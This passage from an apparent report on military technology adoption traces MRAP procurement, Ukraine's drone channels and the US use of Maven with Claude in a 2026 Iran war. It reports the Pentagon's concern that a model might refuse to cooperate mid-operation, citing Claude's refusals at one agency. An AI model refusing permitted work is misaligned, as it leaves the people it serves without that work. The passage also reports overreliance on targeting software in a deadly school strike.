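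Even together, these powers would not give a program three things it needs, the first of which is money. Under the Constitution, the government can spend only what Congress has appropriated. For the MRAPs, Congress provided about $3 billion in extra war funding for 2007, let the Pentagon move another $1.6 billion from other programs, and then added about $17 billion for 2008. This money came outside the regular budget, so it arrived quickly and with less scrutiny. GAO warned that the services had not had to plan for the cost of running the trucks, and the purchase price is usually only about 28 percent of a weapon's lifetime cost.

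A program also has to obey laws outside procurement. The Predator team had to wait for a ruling on an arms-control treaty, which no contracting shortcut would have helped. A priority rating would not give software authority to operate on a secure network. The board that the Pentagon set up in 2026 to remove barriers to AI can waive only rules that do not come from statute.

A president can order people to work on a problem, but if there aren't enough trained mechanics, new ones still have to learn the work.

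### The Defense Production Act in late 2026

Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it. In December 2025 Congress extended it to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). In September 2026 Congress extended it again in a stopgap spending law, but only to December 11 (Congressional Record, 2026). A pending bill would renew it for five years and change several of its provisions (Congressional Research Service, 2026). In early December, days before the deadline, Congress had not settled the budget.

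The Act might not be in force when a president wants to use it in an AI crisis. It lapsed in October and November 2025, and from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War. The government would not lose this power completely during a lapse, because some older statutes also let military orders go first.

According to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, the stopgap law bars the Pentagon from using its funds to start producing an item that had no production money in 2026 or earlier. The Pentagon also cannot raise production rates above what the 2026 funds sustain, or start a project that had no funding in 2026. Gates could not have multiplied MRAP output with money restricted this way.

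Congress can grant exceptions, and this law has several, including up to $2.85 billion for national security systems. *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026), a December 3 briefing by the law firm Akin, reports that the White House had also asked Congress for permission to increase munitions production as part of a further stopgap lasting until March 31. The government had to ask even though it had an emergency production law.

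The president has had little trouble calling projects essential to national defense. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) calls the Act a "piggy bank of sorts" for industrial projects. In October 2026 the administration used the Act to put $42 million into a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. It had already set aside up to $425 million for 13 coal-fired power plants. The money came from $1 billion that Congress had appropriated in 2025. A president could presumably call a data center essential to defense as easily as a pipeline, but finding the money to build one would be harder.

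Physical limits are just as hard to get around. When the administration invoked the Act that October to spend $150 million on raising fuel output, Tom Kloza, an energy adviser to Gulf Oil, told CBS News that "production can't be added regardless of political will" (*Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*). American refineries had no slack, and restarting an idle unit takes months. He thought the Act might speed up some expansions, but not in the short term.

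### Why the trucks could come so quickly

The MRAP had an easier start than most weapons. As SLDinfo's *Is the MRAP Acquisition a Model for Acquisition, Rapid or Otherwise?* (2009) points out, South African engineers had already developed the technology, and American firms adapted it. The Pentagon kept its requirements to a minimum and asked only for designs that needed no development.

Several firms could build the vehicles, and four of the five that received most of the orders had long experience making military or commercial vehicles in large numbers. The Pentagon could also continue the program if some suppliers failed. One of the original nine could not deliver its test vehicles on time, and another firm's trucks fell short of the minimum requirements. The Marine Corps ended both contracts and carried on with the rest.

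The new vehicle also required little change from the people who used it. Soldiers who had driven Humvees needed practice with something taller and heavier, but they still drove in convoys and patrols. Units did not need a new chain of command or a new theory of war, though they had to learn where not to take the trucks, which were poor off the road and awkward in narrow streets.

Michael Sullivan thought other programs could copy the MRAP program by choosing proven technology, keeping requirements few, making suppliers compete and leaving the final integration to the government. He did not think the DX rating and the emergency funding were practical for them. This is an important limit on the MRAP as a model, since those two parts depended most on the emergency.

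### Whether the vehicles were worth it

The program's speed is easier to establish than its value. In an early survey of more than 300 soldiers, respondents were satisfied with the vehicles overall. Defense officials called the vehicles survivable, and the blast tests support this. But none of this evidence shows how many more people would have died in armored Humvees, the realistic alternative.

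The economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan studied Army records of units' vehicles and casualties, and argued in a 2012 *Foreign Affairs* article that MRAPs had been no better at reducing casualties than vehicles with medium armor, such as the armored Humvee, which cost about a third as much. They found a clearer benefit from infantry units' earlier switch from lightly protected vehicles to medium-armored ones. Christopher Lamb and Sally Scudder replied in the same magazine that the MRAP was worth the money.

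Casualty records cannot easily settle the question. Violence in Iraq fell sharply in the second half of 2007, just as the trucks began to arrive in numbers, so a simple count of deaths before and after would overstate their effect. Casualty records could also understate it. If commanders sent the best-protected trucks down the most dangerous roads, the units that had them could suffer as many casualties as the others even though the trucks were saving lives. Insurgents could also respond by changing their bombs or targeting soldiers on foot.

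If Rohlfs and Sullivan are right, the Marine Corps chose the better value in 2005, and Gates's intervention quickly replaced that choice with one three times as expensive. If they are wrong, the 21-month delay probably led to avoidable deaths. An override speeds up bad decisions as well as good ones, and Gates had to decide years before anyone could do this analysis. By the time it was possible, the Pentagon had bought the whole fleet.

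### What an AI system would have in common with a truck

An AI system could be produced much faster than the MRAP. MRAP production took seven months to rise from 64 trucks a month to 1,189, while a military with enough computing power could run thousands of copies of a finished model almost at once. If the military lacked the computing power, a priority rating could move its order for chips ahead of other customers' orders. But chip plants already running at full capacity would be in the same position as the refineries, and could supply the military only by leaving other customers short of chips.

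The Pentagon can also choose from several AI companies, but using several models would mean more kinds of system to connect and support, as it did with the trucks.

Whether an AI model counts as a proven design depends on the job. A model that already summarizes documents for companies could do similar work for a headquarters, and the military could reasonably treat it as a commercial product. A model meant to direct air defenses has no proven predecessor comparable to the South African mine-resistant vehicles. It would also be harder to test in stages. The Pentagon could blow up a truck, see whether the crew compartment survived, and learn most of what it needed to know before placing an order. There is no equally quick test of whether an AI will give good advice in a war unlike any in its training data.

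The Charleston center's record gives some reason for optimism about integration. The center cut the time per truck by about two-thirds in a year, using ordinary workers and better scheduling, and an AI might learn such a job faster. But the center had only 27 arrangements to master, all on vehicles it had on site. Military networks differ from one another much more than the trucks did, and some hold secrets that their owners will not readily expose to a new system.

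The comparison with the MRAP fails on retraining. With little preparation, soldiers could use an AI that answers questions, much as they could drive a new truck. An AI that changed who makes decisions, or how many staff officers a headquarters needs, would threaten people's jobs and require new doctrine. The MRAP program doesn't show whether an emergency can speed up that kind of change. In October 2009, with more than 13,000 of the trucks already in the field, the services were only starting to decide the vehicles' long-term role.

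## Ukraine since 2022: buying and learning outside the ministry's normal channels

Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 threatened Ukraine's survival, whereas the wars that produced the MRAP never threatened that of the United States. Ukraine is therefore the best recent test of whether a war for survival changes military institutions. Ukrainian combat units now choose drones from an online catalogue, and a separate branch of the armed forces specializes in flying them. But most of these arrangements took one to three and a half years to set up, and they work alongside the old system.

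### The normal route

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, interviewed Ukrainian soldiers and officials about how the Defense Ministry buys equipment. Its paper *How and Why Ukraine's Military Is Going Digital* describes a long process. Each unit sends a list of what it needs for the year up through its service to the General Staff, which combines the lists. The ministry's procurement department cuts the combined list to fit the budget. The Defense Procurement Agency then holds tenders and signs contracts, and the equipment goes to a warehouse before it reaches the unit.

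This can take months, and by then the drone may be out of date. If another part of the front becomes more urgent, the unit may not get what it asked for. Its complaints about the equipment almost never reach the manufacturer. But the system gets lower prices through large orders, and the ministry knows what it has in stock.

Early in the war, volunteers and charities made up for much of the delay by buying equipment and driving it to the front. But they depended on donations, so manufacturers could not predict demand or plan production.

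### The new channels

The Ministry of Digital Transformation set up Brave1 in April 2023, together with the Defense Ministry, the General Staff and other bodies. It gives developers grants, helps them test their products and puts them in touch with soldiers. In its first two years, Brave1 awarded more than 540 grants worth 2.2 billion hryvnias, an average of roughly $100,000 each. Ukraine had previously relied on state-owned research and development, according to CSIS's *How Ukraine Rebuilt Its Military Acquisition System Around Commercial Technology*, but through Brave1 a small company could show soldiers a product that no official had asked for.

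In an interview for RBC-Ukraine's *За рік на Brave1 Market було продано дронів на понад 35 млрд* (2026), Brave1's chief, Andriy Hrytseniuk, said the grants were barely noticeable beside what the state spends on finished products. Brave1 cannot waive rules itself, but it has staff whose job is to find obstructive ones and get them rewritten. The changes they have drafted include a law that removed value-added tax from imported ground robots. Hrytseniuk counted more than 50 changed cabinet resolutions and six changed laws.

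The cabinet also gave nearly 700 military units their own procurement money, and local governments could add to it. These units could buy directly from manufacturers without central approval, which removed almost the whole procurement chain. As a result, the ministry had little idea what equipment the forces had or how well it worked. Units tended to buy from firms they already knew, because they couldn't keep in touch with hundreds of suppliers while fighting a war.

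In July 2025 the Defense Procurement Agency launched DOT-Chain Defence, an online catalogue meant to keep this speed while restoring some control. The agency signs an open contract with each manufacturer that caps how much the manufacturer can supply but does not commit the state to buying that amount. When a unit orders from the catalogue, the agency signs an additional agreement for that order. The manufacturer delivers straight to the unit, and the agency pays once the unit has accepted the goods. This removes the annual request and the warehouse, but officials still vet suppliers, sign contracts and enforce spending limits.

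The catalogue started with 12 brigades, which received 38,683 drones in the first two months, according to LB.ua's *Майже пів мільйона дронів та техніки у 2026 році військові отримали* (2026). h.ua's *DOT-Chain Defence* (2026) reports that by November 2026 units had received more than 1.5 million drones and other items worth over 100 billion hryvnias (about $2.3 billion). Delivery averaged eight days for items in stock and six weeks for items ordered in advance. These are official figures, and they measure how quickly equipment arrived but not how useful it was. The agency still bought four in five of its drones through other channels.

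The points scheme, officially called Army of Drones: Bonus, has run in its present form since August 2025. A crew submits video of a hit, and its unit earns points once officials verify it. The unit spends the points on Brave1 Market, an online shop that opened in 2025, and DOT-Chain Defence handles the delivery. Confirmed results therefore determine which unit gets the next batch of drones, a decision normally made by a headquarters. About 95 percent of drone units had joined by April 2026, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine expands 'ePoints' system that rewards battlefield kills with weapons credits* (2026). Hrytseniuk put orders made with points at about 5 billion hryvnias a month since the spring.

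The ministry can also use the scheme to steer what units do. In late 2025 it raised the points for killing or seriously wounding a Russian soldier. UNN's *In Ukraine, the eBall system has been updated* describes later changes that rewarded snipers and gave extra points for new ways of using drones. Defense Minister Mykhailo Fedorov believes the higher reward for casualties worked, and in March 2026 the ministry counted more than 35,300 Russians killed or seriously wounded. But drone numbers were growing at the same time, so the total does not show how much the points contributed.

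The points scheme gives Ukraine a way to measure success, which Rosen thought armies at war often lack. Video is better evidence than what a submarine captain thought he saw through a periscope, but the scheme misses work such as holding a trench or keeping trucks running, which produces no video of a destroyed target. It also gives more equipment to units already good at using it. Ukraine limits the damage by using the points to supplement central supplies.

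Ukraine created its Unmanned Systems Forces as a separate branch in 2024. Since June 2025 their commander, Robert Brovdi, has also led the Drone Line, a presidential project to expand the most effective drone units. Units in a separate branch don't have to compete for people and money inside brigades built around infantry or artillery. A separate branch also lets an officer make a career in drones, which Rosen considers essential to innovation and expects to take many years. Brovdi, who was a businessman before the war, rose to command the branch in about three years.

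Some Drone Line units had money they could spend directly but asked to spend part of it through the state catalogue. The ministry gave them access and a separate budget in spring 2026. In less than two weeks they ordered equipment worth 184.8 million hryvnias (about $4 million), according to *Drone Line units to order UAVs through DOT-Chain Defence weapons marketplace*, a report by the news site Censor.NET. The units wanted to choose their own equipment but were happy to let someone else handle the contracts.

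| Channel | Start | Step of normal procurement it replaced | What stayed central |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brave1 | April 2023 | Official requirement and state research | Large production orders |
| Unmanned Systems Forces | 2024 | Building drone units brigade by brigade | Overall command |
| Unit budgets | In place by mid-2025 | Annual request, approval and tender | Very little |
| DOT-Chain Defence | July 2025 | Annual request and warehouse | Vetting, contracts and payment |
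| Points scheme | August 2025, in its present form | Headquarters' choice of who gets equipment | Points values, verification and payment |

Ukraine might have lost the war in its first weeks, yet the catalogue came almost three and a half years after the invasion. Ukrainians improvised immediately, and for most of that time the fast part of the system depended on people working around the ministry.

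### Delta and the people who built it

Delta is battlefield software that combines drone video and reports of enemy positions on a shared map. Unlike a small drone, it is most useful when every unit has it, so a few enthusiastic units could not get its full benefit alone. In this respect it resembles an AI system meant to serve a whole force.

Delta began with Aerorozvidka, a volunteer group that started flying reconnaissance drones around the time of Ukraine's 2014 revolution. Some of its members joined the armed forces in 2016 as a unit called A2724 and built the first version, according to Scroll.media's *DELTA Officially Adopted by All Defense Forces*. The military later disbanded the unit, but its work continued in a development center that the Defense Ministry opened in 2021. Ukrainian forces used Delta to defend Kyiv in 2022.

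The resistance continued during the war. ITC.ua, citing soldiers who spoke anonymously to the Ukrainian outlet Hromadske, reports that after the invasion the armed forces created two units of experienced programmers, who built intelligence systems that worked with Delta. More than 300 units were connected. Soon after the military leadership changed in early 2024, an order banned the use of Delta together with these systems. The leadership reversed the ban after the defense minister and soldiers complained to Ukraine's foreign partners.

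The armed forces then started breaking up the programming units. They ordered 150 people from one unit to join a brigade, where a soldier with five years in special operations was to become a diesel engineer and someone without a driving license was to drive an infantry fighting vehicle. Commanders called the order a mistake, then left the soldiers' status unresolved for four months while their projects were on hold. The remaining programmers had to turn away units that wanted to connect.

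The soldiers had an obvious grievance, and the account doesn't include the General Staff's explanation. An army short of troops might reasonably question having so many programmers in uniform. But InformNapalm, a volunteer intelligence group that knew some of the soldiers, supported their story.

By August 2024 Ukraine had officially adopted Delta across the defense sector, according to CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Deploys Delta Situational Awareness System Across All Defense Units* reports that the headquarters of the supreme commander-in-chief, who is the president, decided to put it into all units. In August 2025 the new defense minister, Denys Shmyhal, signed another order, which made Delta the single platform for exchanging data and coordinating operations. That October Ukraine announced that Delta was in use at every level of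 the armed forces.

The government officially adopted Delta eight years after its first version and two and a half years after the invasion, and then had to order its adoption again. Even after the second order, the defense publisher Janes thought it unclear when the forces would fully integrate Delta or whether it would become their main command system. Many soldiers used a rival program called Kropyva.

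The benefits could be large. In *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon*, published in August 2026, a battalion chief of staff told the New York Times that the first artillery rounds used to arrive at least 20 minutes after a unit reported a target, and now arrived in three to five. His account covers only one unit.

Delta and the systems linked to it had users and combat experience, and donors were paying for the linked systems' cloud hosting. But in 2024 there was no sure way to keep the programmers who maintained the linked systems. An AGI might maintain such systems itself, but somebody would still decide which networks it could enter and which units could connect to it. Delta's recovery also supports Posen's view that civilians have to intervene, since the defense minister resisted the ban and the president's headquarters ordered the software into every unit.

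### What the war did not quickly change

Steckler expects a total war to reduce most but not all barriers to adopting AI, and Ukraine's experience fits this reasonably well. The new channels mostly removed delays caused by rules, while habits and personnel shortages were harder to change.

Command culture has changed unevenly. *Beyond Technology* (2026), an article in Small Wars Journal, finds that many units already rely on their sergeants' initiative, as NATO armies do, although Ukraine is still modernizing its command structure along these lines. Paperwork also continued after the invasion. Ministry officials told CSIS that the armed forces had produced nearly 20 million paper requests a year at their peak, for things like leave and transfers, and that commanders spent up to 70 percent of their time on clerical work.

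The ministry replaced much of this paperwork with an app called Army+, which more than 800,000 people were using by mid-2025. A commander can approve up to 40 requests at once. This is an improvement, and an AI could probably have delivered it sooner. But commanders still have to approve the requests, and an app cannot make a cautious commander delegate more.

Mobilization was slow for political reasons. Parliament voted in May 2023 to lower the minimum age for mobilization from 27 to 25, but President Volodymyr Zelensky did not sign the bill until April 2024. Two years later the Kyiv Independent described worsening shortages of soldiers, especially in the infantry. Buying drones faster can reduce the number of soldiers a unit needs, but it cannot provide trained soldiers.

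Some training adapted quickly. When soldiers surveyed through the Army+ app said they most wanted to learn to operate drones, the ministry added an online course. Group practice was harder to provide because it meant taking tired troops out of the line, which can't be done through a survey or an app.

The freedom to buy from many suppliers made standardization harder. In 2025 CSIS counted more than 550 types of unmanned system in the public version of the state-backed marketplace. By comparison, the Charleston center that fitted radios to MRAPs had difficulty with 27 layouts. Many of the unmanned systems could not exchange data with Delta, so commanders did not get all the information their own drones collected. The DOT-Chain catalogue grew from about 800 entries in May 2026 to more than 1,800 in November, although these include ammunition and jammers as well as drones.

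Central procurement also remained a source of conflict. In January 2025, almost three years into the war, then defense minister Rustem Umerov refused to renew the contract of the Defense Procurement Agency's director, Maryna Bezrukova, although the agency's supervisory board had voted to keep her. Anti-corruption investigators opened a case into his conduct. Reform continued despite the dispute, and the agency launched its catalogue six months later under a new director.

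### Rubicon: teaching one method

Russia relied more on a central organization to spread what its drone crews had learned. In 2024 its Defense Ministry set up Rubicon, whose detachments fight at the front, mainly against Ukrainian drone crews and supply routes. Rubicon also develops tactics and trains crews from other units, so brigades can learn methods that work for its detachments without each having to discover them.

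Russia's defense ministry was also trying to bring informal drone units under central control. In December 2024, the Institute for the Study of War warned in *Russian Efforts to Centralize Drone Units May Degrade Russian Drone Operations* that this could slow innovation, because independence had helped crews on both sides adapt. Rubicon avoids part of this problem by teaching other units while still fighting and learning. Big Safari had no comparable way to teach the Air Force to use the armed Predator.

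Russia later created its own unmanned systems force. The Irregular Warfare Center, a US government research body, cites Ukraine's commander-in-chief as saying Russia planned to give it 165,000 personnel by the end of 2026. That figure is an enemy general's estimate of a plan, so it is better evidence of the force's intended scale than of its quality.

### What a country at peace could copy

*Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic 2026), an article in the US Army War College's journal *Parameters*, compares Western, Russian and Chinese ways of buying military AI. Ruzic, a defense analyst, deliberately leaves Ukraine out of the comparison. He calls Ukraine a wartime adoption system, meaning a set of mechanisms for turning commercial technology into combat capability while the country's survival is threatened.

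He identifies four features. Civilians pay for urgent needs through fundraising organizations such as United24 and Come Back Alive. Brave1 moves commercial technology into combat within weeks. Programmers work close to the units that use their software and update it under fire. Small firms, volunteer engineers and soldiers work together with little separation between supplier and customer.

Ruzic argues that the whole system would not work in peacetime, because only a threat to the country's existence makes people accept so much personal risk and so little regulation. Other states could still copy parts of it, such as placing engineers with units or tying contracts to results in combat. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, agrees that the model would not transfer directly to the United States, and adds that the model leads to redundant equipment and complicates logistics.

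A 2026 Australian Army Research Centre paper, which draws on interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers, calls the pace a structural shift in how countries develop and use military capability, rather than a temporary effect of war. This may be true of drone technology, which will keep changing quickly wherever there is a market for it. The claim is less convincing for institutions, because all the Ukrainian evidence comes from a country under attack.

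The catalogue is probably the easiest part to copy, because it mainly requires contracts signed in advance and a legislature willing to let units choose. By August 2026, NATO, France and the United States had announced similar platforms, according to InternetUA's *Через DOT-Chain Defence військові за рік отримали понад мільйон дронів* (2026).

A comparison with Canada shows how much the scale of Ukraine's drone buying depends on the war. *Canada's Drone Marketplace Placed Its First Orders* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026), a post on an investment blog, says that Canada's marketplace opened in July 2026 and that two manufacturers reported their first orders in November, for 100 systems each with an option for up to 5,000. Less than four months from launch to first order is quick for peacetime procurement, but Ukraine's catalogue had delivered almost 39,000 drones to 12 brigades in half that time.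 The Canadian systems may be larger and more expensive, but Canada also isn't using up drones in combat.

The points scheme would be much harder to copy because it needs a steady supply of real targets. An army at peace could award points in exercises, but exercises can miss serious faults, as they did with the Mark 14 torpedo. Ruzic proposes that the Pentagon test its systems with allies who are already at war, and Ukraine has invited foreign manufacturers to test theirs there since July 2025. This gives a state at peace evidence from combat, but only if another country is fighting the kind of war it expects to fight.

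He thinks the Pentagon could make these changes with its existing powers and budget, and points to Replicator's 18-to-24-month timetable as a model. But Replicator fell far short of its target, so the timetable is weak evidence that these changes would work without a war.

Delta's way of sharing information would be cheap to copy but might meet more resistance. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point recommends it to the US Army, where a sensor's report usually travels up a chain of command before anyone fires. In Delta, a drone crew, an analyst and an artillery unit can all work from the same record of a target. To get the same benefit, American headquarters would have to let units act on information without prior approval, and accept this change without the pressure of an invasion.

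## Maven in the 2026 war with Iran: a new model inside an old system

When the United States went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026, it had its own counterpart to Delta, the Maven Smart System. Maven puts intelligence from satellites, drones and other sources on one map and helps staff choose targets and the weapons to strike them. It also included Claude, a large language model (an AI system trained mainly on text) made by the American company Anthropic. With Claude's help, US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Of the public cases, this is the strongest evidence that a military can use one of the most capable AI models of its day in combat.

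The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic the day before. It kept using Claude anyway, and by its own account took about seven months to stop.

### From drone video to a shared map

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording more video than its analysts could watch. The first algorithms only labeled objects in the footage. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that a week after combat trials began, the algorithms could identify people, vehicles and types of buildings with about 80 percent accuracy. Google helped at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, then became the main industrial partner, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*.

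Labeling objects left most of the analysts' work undone. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Maven, recalled that analysts had spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it. They gathered information from separate systems, sometimes using printouts from terminals in different places, and moved it between systems by hand.

The software that replaced this arrangement took years to develop. Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Maven Smart System* traces it to late 2020 and the first Scarlet Dragon exercise, in which the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters, worked with a Marine force. Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) presents the project as a successful collaboration among companies, commanders and soldiers. By 2024 Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, had a version that drew on 179 data sources.

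Maven had more than 20,000 users by May 2025. CSIS infers that it had about 80,000 by the spring of 2026, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. That is well beyond niche adoption, but still a small share of the Pentagon's nearly three million employees. On March 9, 2026, nine days into the war, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven, then nine years old, become a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget.

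Claude was a late addition to Maven. In November 2024, fifteen months before the war, Palantir and Anthropic announced that they would bring it to classified networks, where no other frontier company had yet deployed a model. Palantir's software already had a layer that could give a language model access to Maven's data. Analysts could then ask questions in ordinary language, and the model could look for patterns across thousands of objects that the older algorithms had labeled.

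### What the target counts measure

The best-known figures for Maven's speed come from an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produces Maven's image-recognition models. Steckler reports that, by the official's figures, the military could process fewer than 100 targets a day before Maven, 1,000 with computer vision and 5,000 with Claude. CSIS attributes the same tenfold and fivefold gains to an anonymous official in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

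The strike figures come from other sources. Vision of Humanity attributes the first-day total to Central Command, and the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count for the first 38 days. Al-Monitor (2026) reports CSIS's estimate of the later pace of strikes.

| Targets | What the figure counts | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 a day | Processed before Maven | Intelligence official |
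| 1,000 a day | Processed with computer vision | Intelligence official |
| 5,000 a day | Processed with Claude added | Intelligence official |
| About 1,000 | Struck in the first 24 hours | Central Command |
| 300 to 500 a day | Struck once the campaign had settled, after three weeks | CSIS |
| More than 13,000 | Struck in the first 38 days | White House |

The campaign averaged about 340 strikes a day, roughly a fifteenth of the number of targets Maven could supposedly process. So for most of the war, something other than Maven's capacity probably limited the bombing, such as the supply of aircraft and munitions or a shortage of targets worth hitting.

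Even on the first day, the number of strikes matched what the official said computer vision could handle without a language model. Claude was used heavily. The Decoder, citing the Washington Post, reports that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. But the strike totals aren't enough to determine how much slower the campaign would have been without Claude.

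The opening was also less of a break with the past than the official's figures suggest. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the opening's tempo was more than double that of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A military with enough staff and time to prepare could already bomb on a large scale.

The saving in labor may be greater. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 war that had more than 2,000, according to an assessment that CSIS quotes. An exercise is easier than a war, but a hundredfold difference leaves a lot of room for error. Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* reports a bigger claim by Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar. He says that planning 1,000 strikes in a day used to take 50 people two weeks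 and now takes one person four hours, which is a thousandfold saving if the 50 worked 40-hour weeks. Sankar's company sells the software, and both Palantir and the Pentagon declined to comment on Maven's performance when Al-Monitor asked in April.

### Speed without a measure of accuracy

In tests at the 18th Airborne Corps in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent. Kane and Chaudhry found no newer public data, so the gap may have closed or widened since. The early figure of 80 percent came from different trials, so the lower 2024 figure doesn't show that Maven got worse.

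Staff review the software's labels, so a mislabeled object does not automatically become a target. US doctrine also requires them to positively identify a target, estimate the harm to civilians and get a legal review before a commander approves a strike. These checks take time, and intelligence officials have said they want Maven to support 1,000 good targeting decisions an hour. At that rate, a cell of 20 people would have 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision.

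People also get used to trusting a machine. In 2003 American Patriot air defense batteries, operating largely in automatic mode, shot down one British and one American aircraft over Iraq and killed three crew members. Kane and Chaudhry point out that the Patriot was a mature system with one narrow job, whereas a language model does many jobs and changes every few months.

On the first day of the Iran war, a strike hit a primary school in Minab and killed at least 156 people, most of them children. The New York Times, citing US officials, reported that an investigation had found the United States responsible. Bloomberg reported that Central Command staff had relied too much on Maven. According to Clubic, Sankar disputes this and thinks human error more likely, but he defers to the final report. Kane and Chaudhry think the evidence so far points to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases.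 If they are right, the failure was in a slow part of adoption, keeping records current and connecting them, and a faster system would only deliver the same errors to commanders sooner.

### A faster version of the same war

Steckler accepts that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of the strikes, but argues that this neither brought strategic success nor changed how America fights. He compares the strike totals to the hundreds of thousands of attack sorties in Vietnam, which were a notoriously poor measure of progress.

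His point about success is weaker evidence about adoption, since a military can adopt a technology fully and still lose, or win battles in a war whose political aims are out of reach. His point about the way of fighting matters more because the adoption lag ends only when a technology changes how a military fights. American aircraft and missiles hit targets that a headquarters had chosen, as they had in 2003, and Maven mostly changed the work inside the headquarters.

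Horowitz's explanation of why the original Project Maven was easy to adopt probably still applied. Pilots kept their aircraft and commanders kept the right to approve strikes. Adoption would face a harder test if the services switched to the 20-person targeting cell and abolished the other 1,980 jobs.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Under its July 2025 contract with Anthropic, the Pentagon could not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. When the two renegotiated, the Pentagon wanted to drop these limits and allow any lawful use, but Anthropic refused. According to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026), the Pentagon held that the military has its own procedures for deciding how to use a tool it has bought. It did not want to argue over individual cases with a private company.

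On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. Soon after, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was designating the company a supply chain risk, a label usually applied to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) quotes Hegseth's order that no military contractor could do any business with the company, effective immediately. Sullivan notes that less than 24 hours later, the military was reportedly using Anthropic's Claude to begin its operations in Iran.

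Within days, Capital Brief quoted an investor in defense companies as saying that these contractors were already replacing Claude. The Pentagon was much slower. On March 17 its chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving the Iran operations to another model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

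On May 1, nine weeks after the designation, the Pentagon expanded the list of frontier AI vendors authorized for its most secret networks from one to eight. But in June it was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

Accounts conflict over when Maven stopped using Claude. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on September 10 that about 90 percent of classified work had moved off Anthropic's products and that Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that Claude was still in use in late September, including in operations against Iran, and multiple sources said it was embedded in Maven. The Pentagon announced on October 5 that it had stopped using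 Anthropic's products, more than five weeks after its deadline (BBC report, carried by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*).

Michael was defending a policy he had helped to make, and many of the BBC's sources were anonymous. Both accounts could be partly true if the Pentagon had moved only some of Maven's functions. On either account, replacing the model took months, even though the president had ordered it and competitors were eager for the work.

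Some of the delay was technical. Michael said that classified systems "take a lot of work to integrate on", and Lauren Kahn, a former defense official, told the BBC that these tools are not "plug and play". The war probably contributed too. Staff considered Claude critical for sorting large amounts of information, and a former senior official described concern about moving to OpenAI and other tools. People in the middle of a campaign had good reason to keep a tool they knew and put off a change their leaders wanted, even though a crisis is supposed to speed up change.

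### Compelling a supplier or replacing it

According to an NPR report reproduced in Stealth Edit Watch's *NPR Expands Context on Anthropic-Pentagon Feud*, the government had threatened both to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic allow wider use of Claude and to blacklist the company. These threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Claude as essential to national defense and the other treated it as a danger. The government blacklisted Anthropic instead of using the Act, so nobody knows whether a court would have let it use the Act to rewrite a company's terms of use.

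The blacklisting did not make Anthropic give in. The company says it has lost billions of dollars in business, but in November it raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. With that much money from investors, a company can afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer, which most arms makers could not.

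The government has had more success establishing its right to exclude a supplier. It had designated Anthropic under two laws. In August, a California judge ruled against one designation, finding that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against the company for speaking publicly. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

The Pentagon had argued that lives could be lost if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. It cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's objection to a potential operation. The majority found the concern reasonable and did not require hostile intent, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Seventeen former national security officials countered that Hegseth had announced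 the decision first and supplied reasons afterwards. In their filing, they warned that the ruling could discourage companies from setting safeguards at all, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The ban remains in force. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael telling CNBC on November 20 that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities",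 a narrower statement than the one in October.

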